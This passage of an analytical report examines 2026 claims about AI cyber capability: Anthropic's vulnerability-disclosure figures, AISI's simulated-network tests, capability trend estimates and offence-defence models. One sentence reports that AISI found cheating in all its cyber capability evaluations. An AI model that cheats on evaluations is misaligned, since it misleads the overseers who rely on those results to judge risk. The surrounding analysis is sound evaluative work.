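The fairest simple calculation of the fix rate divides 629 fixes by 5,087 reports, which gives 12.4%. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but Anthropic had not shared most of those 37,966 suspected flaws outside the company, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. The 6,009 confirmed findings are also the wrong denominator. Only 1,862 of the reports had come through the outside firms, and Anthropic admits that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

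Even that is a little harsh, because many of the reports were recent. By Garrity's September count, the late-August ledger listed about 2,300 findings as reported or fixed, so more than half of the 5,087 had been with maintainers for under ten weeks. But even if all 629 fixes were for older reports, nearly three-quarters of those reports would still lack a fix, unless Anthropic later removed many of them as duplicates. The critics used the wrong number, but they are right that most findings have not been fixed.

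The figures of 217 and 629 both describe 2 November. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated the dashboard's 2 November total of 629, which could give the impression that maintainers had fixed another 412 flaws in four weeks. (The 18,000 in the title are problems in Anthropic's own systems and belong to neither record.) KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that the 217 are part of the 629. The dashboard total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, but the ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed".

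Disclosure rules may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, and Garrity notes that Anthropic's policy includes a 45-day wait after a patch. But the ledger evidently lags behind Anthropic's dashboard by more than this wait can explain. The dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in late August, and more than 45 days later the ledger still had only 217 marked as fixed.

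VulnCheck's most damaging comparison is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but "just 15 additional fixes". The 15 is the change in the number of fixes in the ledger, which rose from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. It had been 97 in May, according to Anthropic. Maintainers were fixing flaws much faster than VulnCheck's figure suggests, but far more slowly than Claude was producing candidates.

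VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic's true positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic counts as true positives both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The two trends are therefore consistent, but a rate defined this way is weak evidence that the reports are useful. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure.

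VulnCheck calculates a duplicate rate of 4.4% by dividing 1,654 duplicates by all 37,966 findings, which makes Anthropic's results look better. A finding can be labeled a duplicate only once it is in the ledger, and 22.5% of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates. If the unreported candidates overlap to the same extent, Claude has found far fewer distinct flaws than the headline number.

VulnCheck's 442 CVEs are not a subset of the 629 fixes. Many fixes never receive a CVE, and Anthropic's dashboard lists only 230 CVE records, so about 200 of VulnCheck's entries come from elsewhere. VulnCheck calculates that the 442 make up about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026. That total includes three months before Glasswing began, and KIberblick notes that Anthropic's records omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products. The 0.5% also excludes other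 AI discoveries, such as AISLE's in curl, so it is not AI's share of new CVEs. The count has grown quickly since April, when VulnCheck could credit Anthropic's researchers with 40 CVEs, only one of which explicitly came from Glasswing.

Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let a stranger read the site's database. VulnCheck treats the low rate as a sign that the flaws are of little use to criminals. But Glasswing exists to get flaws patched before attackers learn of them, so the rate would also be low if Glasswing were succeeding. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the 442 with equally serious flaws that other people found and disclosed in the same months.

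### Who gains from the alarm

Tom's Hardware called the April announcement a sales pitch, noting that Anthropic wants large companies and governments as customers and that OpenAI had issued similar warnings about its own models as early as 2019. But it concluded that the announcement was "part-marketing, part-truth". Anthropic has since begun to sell the capability it warned about, offering the newer model through a product called Claude Security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The company also has a reason to impress investors. On 10 November it began marketing 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The sale would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion.

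Anthropic has a motive to overstate the danger, but that doesn't show that its claim is false. A company would gain from announcing a dangerous model whether or not it had one, so the announcement itself deserves little weight, and the case that the model is dangerous has to rest on results that somebody else judged. Anthropic also published several of the facts that critics use against it, including the 4.4% figure in its system card and the low number of patches on its dashboard.

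Many of the critics sell something too. Fort's article about curl ends with an offer of a paid AISLE audit. KIberblick, which points out VulnCheck's commercial interest, runs its own AI search for vulnerabilities. Semgrep, whose experiment supports Anthropic's side, sells scanners. These interests differ. AISLE benefits if customers believe that AI discovery is powerful and they don't need Anthropic's model for it, so it has no reason to play down the danger as a whole. VulnCheck and Grossman's employer, which sell help with sorting flaws, benefit if customers believe that most flaws don't matter.

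Stenberg, who sells support for curl but no scanner, has less at stake and has disappointed both camps. He dismissed the Mythos hype in May, but in October he told opponents of AI that its vulnerability reports are "typically accurate and correct" and that no responsible project can ignore them (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

### Which premises still stand

AISLE's record on curl has since refuted the premise that hard targets yield little, even though Anthropic's own scans of curl found only minor flaws. Critics who complained about the 198 reviews were right about the ratings, which reviewers and maintainers have marked down heavily, but their complaint is no longer a good reason to doubt that thousands of serious flaws exist. The Firefox test was as narrow as critics said, but the case that the danger is real no longer depends much on it.

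The argument about cheaper models is partly proven. AISLE's system has beaten Anthropic's model on one difficult program, but nobody has shown that small models can find the subtler flaws without being told where to look. The critics' strongest premise is the gap between findings and fixes, which holds even with the better figure of 12.4%. Commercial interest remains a good reason to distrust announcements from either side.

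The claim that the danger is overstated is mostly right about how AI tools label bugs. They call too many bugs vulnerabilities and rate too many vulnerabilities as severe. A planner who goes by maintainers' ratings should cut Claude's count of serious flaws by nearly half. The claim is much weaker on exploit development, where the critics showed that one test was too easy but not that the model lacked the skill.

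## The claim that AI capability has jumped

The claim that AI capability jumped in 2026 rests mostly on exploit development, where the critics' case is weakest. A jump, or step change, is a result well outside the range expected from an earlier trend. Testing for one requires a trend fitted before the result arrived, an idea of how far earlier results strayed from it, and a test hard enough to measure the new model, of which there were few in April 2026.

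### Growth that only looks like a jump

Fast, steady growth is easy to mistake for a step change. Something that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, so a board that reviews AI risk once a year would see an apparent jump at every review, even if the growth rate stayed the same.

A model can also cross a threshold while staying on trend. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". A small improvement could be enough to move a model from "High" to "Critical", so the change in rating doesn't show how much the model improved.

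Tests that count only complete successes exaggerate progress in a similar way. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it will finish about 3% of attacks. A modest gain to 97% per step raises that to 38%, eleven times as many.

The number of flaws found can also rise because somebody paid for more searching. Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because testers can hold the budget constant, but it affects nearly every count of flaws found since April.

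### How long a task a model can finish

Before Mythos Preview appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had fitted a trend to autonomous AI cyber capability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. Models were tested on small, self-contained tasks that each required finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rate across all the tasks, it calculated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

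AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps comparisons between old and new models fair, but the results understate what a well-funded user could achieve. They probably understate recent growth too, because recent models gain the most from a higher limit. In July, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate apparent progress if newer models cheat more successfully.

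In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

The revision changes how much progress should count as a surprise. The November estimate, a doubling time of 8 months, implies growth of about 54% over five months, while the February estimate of 4.7 months implies about 109%. A model that doubled the record in five months would therefore look like a jump under the November estimate but ordinary progress under the February one.

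Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI's tests were too easy to show by how much. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Few people had tried those six tasks, so how long they would take a person is also uncertain.

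Other researchers had found that growth was speeding up before April. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison. Lyptus estimated that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. Adding Mythos Preview shortened that only to 4 months, though one extra model rarely changes a fitted line much.

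### Attacks on simulated networks

Real attacks involve many machines and many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. That 38% gain is large but much less dramatic than the change from no completed attacks to three. Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computer systems.

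AISI later received a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good versions finished nine of twenty attempts between them, the newer one would finish at least three more than the older one about 18% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

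Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, no security staff oppose it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are not a good estimate of its success rate against real companies. These conditions weaken the comparison between models much less, because Opus 4.6 had the same advantages and did worse.

### Seven months early

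Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to get around the limits of individual tests. The method gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best match the published results. The index can therefore compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It also accounts for the large gain in ability that a few extra points on a nearly perfect score can represent.

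Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13). On that trend, a model this strong would have arrived in about November 2026, or at some point between July 2026 and May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5). Mythos Preview's lead is a step change by any reasonable reading of the definition, but GPT-5.5's is borderline.

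Only one of the index's benchmarks is specifically about defence. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a test that Anthropic itself designed, which uses programs that control cryptocurrency. Epoch AI put the exploitable share of ExploitGym's flaws at about 65%, but its results hardly change if the share is anywhere above half.

Many people concluded in the spring that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some of them were comparing it with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as strong as GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's partners received a much stronger version. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, but they used AISI's April scores, which predate AISI's report on the newer version.

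Saturated benchmarks also hid the difference. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score about as high as its design allows, which may be below 100% if some questions are faulty. Two models can both reach that limit even if one would do far better on harder problems. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which came out later, were hard enough to show the difference.

### More flaws found, and more money to find them

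The evidence on discovery, by contrast, comes mainly from counts of flaws that companies disclosed or fixed. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 organisations and found 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement. That count includes fixes of every severity and from every source, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily find all the flaws.

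The companies' own accounts are favourable, but it is hard to measure progress from them. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher, but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported using several companies' models to complete a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

Funding to search for vulnerabilities arrived at the same time as the model. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was paying for similar work through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. That much extra searching could have increased the number of flaws found several times over without any improvement in the model.

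The number of flaws an AI search finds also depends on whether the program has been searched this way before. The first thorough AI search of an old program can turn up mistakes that have accumulated over decades, leaving fewer for the second to find. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the number of Firefox fixes will stay at its higher level or fall as the old flaws run out. Neither the rise nor a later fall would prove that the models' ability had suddenly changed.

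### An experiment with a fixed budget

To separate skill from spending, researchers would have to run an older and a newer model on the same programs with the same budgets. Here are some invented results, in distinct, valid vulnerabilities found:

| | $10,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 30 |
| Newer model | 15 | 45 |

The tenfold increase in budget tripled the number of flaws found, from 10 to 30, and the new model then raised it by only 50%, to 45. The public would normally see only the 10 flaws from before the new model and the 45 from after it, and might naturally conclude that AI had become 4.5 times better at finding flaws.

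In an experiment that compares two models, both should start with identical copies of the code and the same supporting software, and neither should see what the other has found. The budget should include the reviewers' time, and reviewers should not know which model wrote a report. As in any test of discovery, the flaws should be ones that nobody has published.

Researchers should also test several budgets. If the older model never found more than 30 flaws however much they spent, the newer model would be finding flaws that the older one could not. If the older model found 45 flaws with a budget of $200,000, the newer model would have halved the cost of finding that many.

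In April, Carlini and colleagues ran both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 open-source targets. Opus 4.6 caused some 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, if those counts don't overlap. Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also gained complete control of the program, the most serious result, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. These results fit the idea that discovery improved moderately and exploit development improved sharply. But the comparison equalized the number of runs, not the cost, and a newer model may do more work in each run. The comparison also comes from the company that sells both models.

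### The models of autumn 2026

A more recent comparison comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular is a security firm that worked with OpenAI to test the model. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives a model real, current software and devices and a goal to achieve, with no planted flaw. Some of the challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table breaks down the success rates and adds results from Irregular's other tests:

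| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. At equal token prices, its successful runs cost much less. This comparison is better evidence of a gain in discovery skill than the counts from Glasswing's partners, because both models attempted the same challenges. But the benchmark mixes discovery with exploit development, so it does not measure discovery skill alone.

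The gains were also uneven. The ability to evade detection hardly changed, and neither model solved an elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, which suggests that Irregular did not predict difficulty very accurately.

OpenAI's own tests also show a large rise in capability, and they show how quickly benchmarks become outdated. Alex Goryachev reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model. OpenAI then rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the old ones in training. On ExploitGym the model scored 42.4%, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview in the spring.

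On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one has no such path and has stronger security controls. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it over five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

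| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

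In July, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack on a simulated network would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5. The estimates come from different networks and calculations, so they don't show exactly how fast costs fell, but GPT-5.5, the newer model, attacked a better-protected network for less.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Nobody has yet shown that the model could do the same to a company whose staff are trying to stop it.

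The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Zero Energy can't establish a step change under the strict definition on its own, because it is a new test with results from three models, all from one company, and there is no earlier trend for them to break. De Zoete's surprise is some evidence, since AISI's staff know the field well and had expected slower progress, but an expectation is less precise than a fitted trend.

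### One jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. There are three possibilities. Mythos Preview could have been an outlier, in which case later models would return to the old trend. Capability could have jumped once and then continued to improve at the old rate. The rate of improvement could also have increased.

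The summer results suggested progress had slowed again. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described its lead on cyber tests as modest. But GPT-6 Astra reached 59% in September. If Mythos Preview had been an outlier seven months ahead of an unchanged trend, no model should have passed it until about November. Astra's score makes the outlier explanation unlikely, though it could still hold if the true lead was only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

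Choosing between a single shift and a steeper slope is harder. Even at the old pace, time horizons would have roughly doubled between April and September, so some of the autumn improvement was to be expected. But large gains kept arriving, which supports a steeper slope. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many real-system challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about ten weeks later and needed only 36% as much time on Zero Energy. There were gains outside OpenAI too. A Mozilla engineer reported that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

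A faster trend therefore looks more likely than a single jump, but its speed is unknown. The autumn results come from different tests, and several count only complete successes. A reliable estimate would require running the pre-April and autumn models on the same longer, harder tasks with the same budgets.

### When the difference matters to a planner

Whether AI capability jumped or grew steadily makes little difference to decisions about the present. A model that can break into a network is equally dangerous whether it arrived early or on schedule. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet and installing patches within hours. That advice would be just as sound if capability had grown steadily.

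The difference matters for projects that take a long time. Suppose a bank believes that its old payment system will be unsafe once AI agents can handle tasks eight times as long as they can now. Replacing the system will take 16 months. An eightfold increase requires three doublings, so the bank's position depends on the trend it assumes:

| Assumption | Time until the system is unsafe | Result for a 16-month project |
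|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 24 months | 8 months to spare |
| The same trend, after another one-off jump of 7 months | 17 months | 1 month to spare |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | About 14 months | About 2 months late |

A one-off jump uses up the bank's spare time once, while a faster trend shortens the time available for every later project too, so the bank would also need to learn to replace its systems faster. If it can't tell which it faces, it can start with the parts of the work that take longest and postpone those it could speed up with more money.

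The cause of the rise in discoveries affects how a software maker staffs its review of vulnerability reports. If most of the rise came from a burst of spending on old code, reports should decline once the credits run out and the old flaws are gone, so temporary reviewers could be enough. If the models have become much better, each new model may bring another flood of reports, and permanent staff make more sense.

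Spending also affects how well restricting access to the best models protects defenders. If a model found more vulnerabilities because it was more skilled, attackers without access can't easily replace it. But if it found more because its users spent more on running it, a well-funded attacker could get similar results by running an older model more often.

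## The claim that attackers gain more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can run the same AI model on the same code, so faster progress in AI capability does not show which side benefits. A report of a new flaw would help a criminal write an exploit as much as it helps a maintainer write a patch. Whether the flaw does harm depends mostly on who found it first and how soon users install a fix.

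### A ratio that changes with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, express the offence-defence balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier. If a bank spends $3 million on security and a gang must spend at least $1 million for an even chance of getting in, the ratio is 3.

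Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if they keep spending in the same proportion. Scholars had often treated it as fixed for a given era of technology. For example, a wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can walk around it. Doubling the spending extends the wall along the whole border and provides far more than twice the protection.

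The ratio also varies between targets. According to a Belfer Center summary of an article in the journal *International Security*, the balance between offense and defense is meaningful only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Attackers could therefore gain more than defenders when the target is a hospital with old equipment, but not when it is a browser that updates itself overnight.

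### The case for attackers

The oldest argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every one. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools can therefore favour attackers even when both sides adopt them at the same pace. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning they rarely faced skilled attackers because there were so few. AI could remove that protection by making the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Irregular sells security work, so it benefits if customers believe this.

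Lohn (2026) answers this claim mathematically in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. Valuable targets usually have several layers of defence, and an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer independently stops half of all attempts, ten layers let through about one in 1,000. If AI then doubles the number of attempts, one extra layer cancels the increase, and ten extra layers are enough to cancel a thousandfold increase. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure. In one example, 100,000 of these attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5%.

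This reply depends on the layers failing independently, but one flaw in an internet-facing server can let an attacker bypass several at once. Lohn accepts that an exposed web service may have few layers. GPT-6.2 Astra also got through the stronger security controls of AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. But nobody was monitoring that network, and Lohn's second example relies heavily on detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evading detection, so defenders may have lost the least ground in active monitoring.

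Attackers also gain from slow patching. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) measures the dangerous period as the time needed to fix a flaw minus the time to develop an exploit. If a company takes 40 days to install a fix and attackers take 30 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the exposure rises to 37 days. If the company then halves its own time to 20 days, it is still exposed for 17 days, 7 more than before either side had AI.

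The National Academies expect this kind of imbalance because validating alerts, coordinating teams and deploying patches are harder to speed up than an attacker's work. A bad patch can stop a hospital's computers, while an attacker usually loses little when an attack fails. However, some defenders have already automated the slow part. A browser maker can send one update to every user, and Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends more defences like this, where one action protects many users.

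Automatic updates don't protect machines that no longer receive them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations whose security lags behind, argues that a shortage of skilled human labour used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI could remove the shortage. A small firm with a ten-year-old server may have been safe only because nobody competent had time to attack it.

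Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* replies that automating one skill need not produce many more successful attacks, because something else, such as fear of retaliation, may be holding attackers back. Grossman similarly argues that criminals already have more usable targets than they can handle. Both arguments weaken as AI takes over more of the attack. A model that only finds flaws leaves the other limits in place, but the models AISI tested carried out whole intrusions.

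### The case for defenders

A company that sells closed software can give an AI agent the source code, while outsiders have to work from the finished program. The company also knows what the code is supposed to do and can test repairs. Open-source projects don't have this advantage in access, because attackers can read the source code too. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the research as inconclusive on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more.

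*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the most advanced zero-days and exploits used to be costly specialist products for governments, brokers and companies that sell hacking tools. Cheap AI search therefore gives ordinary defenders something that well-funded attackers could already buy. The paper also warns that checking, patching and shipping fixes does not become cheaper at the same rate, especially in open source.

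Some defenders also get the best models first, as Glasswing's partners did in April, but they can lose that access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

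The best argument for defenders is that they can remove flaws before release. Nobody then has to install a patch, and attackers have no patch to study. This avoids the slow stage, but only for new code. AI is also increasing the amount of new code, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry about poor-quality programs from people with little expertise who rely on AI to write software. Checking before release helps only if it removes flaws faster than AI-assisted programming adds them.

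### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of the race for zero-days. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker keeps only those that the defender has missed:

**zero-days left to the attacker = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

The middle column of this table applies the formula to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number. The right-hand column uses the same assumptions, except that defenders fix only half of what they find.

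| Flaws each side finds | Left to the attacker if defenders fix every find | Left if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 300 | 210 | 255 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |
| 700 | 210 | 455 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the few flaws each side has found are mostly different. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that the attacker struggles to find one the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defensive line has gaps until it is dense enough. They concluded that automated discovery would probably favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal.

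The recovery depends on defenders fixing more than half of the flaws they find. Otherwise, the attacker's total never falls, however hard both sides search. Software whose maintainers keep fixing only one reported flaw in eight, roughly the rate in Anthropic's programme by early November, will never reach the second half of the curve, where that total falls. A browser maker like Mozilla, which fixes the flaws it finds, could reach it.

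### Few flaws or many, and the same flaw twice

The formula also explains an old disagreement about whether defenders should search for flaws at all. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the defender's work removes one of the attacker's. If the program has 200 flaws, the same effort removes 50. Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the argument against searching to Eric Rescorla, who claimed in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. They say the most sophisticated study of rediscovery supports Rescorla, though not conclusively.

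Nobody knows how many flaws a large program has. AI tools kept finding vulnerabilities in curl after years of heavy auditing, which is a reason to doubt low estimates.

The claim also assumes that both sides search at random. Two people who run the same model with similar instructions will probably look in similar places, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours the defender. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 500. If both search at random, about 25 flaws overlap, which leaves the attacker with 475 that the defender has not found. If half of the attacker's finds match the defender's, the attacker is left with 250.

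AI systems evidently differ considerably in which flaws they find, since AISLE's found some in curl that Anthropic's and OpenAI's had missed. A defender who uses only one model is therefore protected mainly against attackers who use a similar one. Running several different systems should remove more of the flaws an attacker could find.

### A team that fixes 100 flaws a week

Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a week and works on one at a time. Reports arrive at random moments, and some flaws take longer to fix than others. In the standard version of this queue, the average time from report to fix, in weeks, is:

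**average wait = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

| Reports per week | Average wait | Average number of open flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (about 34 hours) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When the number of flaws arriving each week rises from 80 to 95, an increase of 19%, the wait for a fix quadruples. At 80, the team can fix 20 more flaws a week than arrive, so it soon recovers from a busy spell. At 95, it can fix only five more. At 110, the backlog grows by ten flaws a week and reaches 520 after a year, even though the team still fixes 100 a week.

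Sorting reports can keep the dangerous ones from waiting long. If ten of the 95 weekly reports are dangerous and the team always drops other work for them, those ten wait about two hours on average. But the team has to recognise them, and Faghani expects that to get harder under overload, because people with too many reports to read rank them badly.

How long an overload lasts depends on where the flaws come from. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, searchers can exhaust a fixed stock of flaws, while in Faghani's the pool refills as programmers write new code and add new components. Suppose programmers add 80 flaws a week to a pool of 8,000, and searchers find 1% of the pool each week. The team can handle the resulting 80 reports a week. If AI then doubles the searchers' rate to 2%, reports initially rise to 160 a week.

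Reports jump to 160 a week, but searchers can't keep finding more flaws than programmers add. As the number of hidden flaws falls towards 4,000, reports fall back towards 80 a week. They exceed the team's capacity for about 16 months, and the backlog grows to roughly 1,600 flaws. Clearing it takes almost two and a half years more. The defenders end up better off, because attackers have half as many hidden flaws to find, but for nearly four years they have a backlog of known flaws. Extra staff for the first 16 months would prevent most of the backlog. Each further improvement in the models would start another surge in reports.

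### Two queueing models with AI added

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open flaws as a queue with two exits. A flaw leaves when a defender patches it or when an attacker exploits it for the first time. Defenders patch at a fixed rate, while attacks increase with the number of open flaws. In their example, AI makes new flaws appear four times as fast and attackers work four times as fast. Defenders may or may not get the same boost. The table gives rates per unit of time:

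| Who uses AI | New flaws | Patching capacity | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| Attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

When both attackers and defenders use AI, everything happens four times as fast, so the number of exploited flaws quadruples, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at about 41%. That share rises to 66% if only attackers use AI.

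The published rates are not quite consistent. Every flaw is eventually either patched or exploited, so with 20 arrivals and at most 2.5 patches, attackers must eventually exploit at least 17.5. The same arithmetic gives at least 2.5 without AI and at least 10 with AI on both sides. The order of the three cases stays the same after this correction, but planners should not use 13.23 in a forecast.

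The result when both sides use AI depends on AI permanently quadrupling the supply of flaws. That could happen if AI-assisted programmers wrote four times as much code with the same rate of flaws. If AI only finds old flaws sooner, the increase is temporary, as in the refilling pool.

Yun and colleagues tested the general approach, though not the AI example, on records of more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. A version of their queue closely matched the number of open flaws. Very long waits for a patch were much more common than in the simple queue above, so the formula for the average wait understates the worst delays. They also estimate that moving a fixed maintenance budget to the times of greatest need could cut the average number of open flaws by over 90%.

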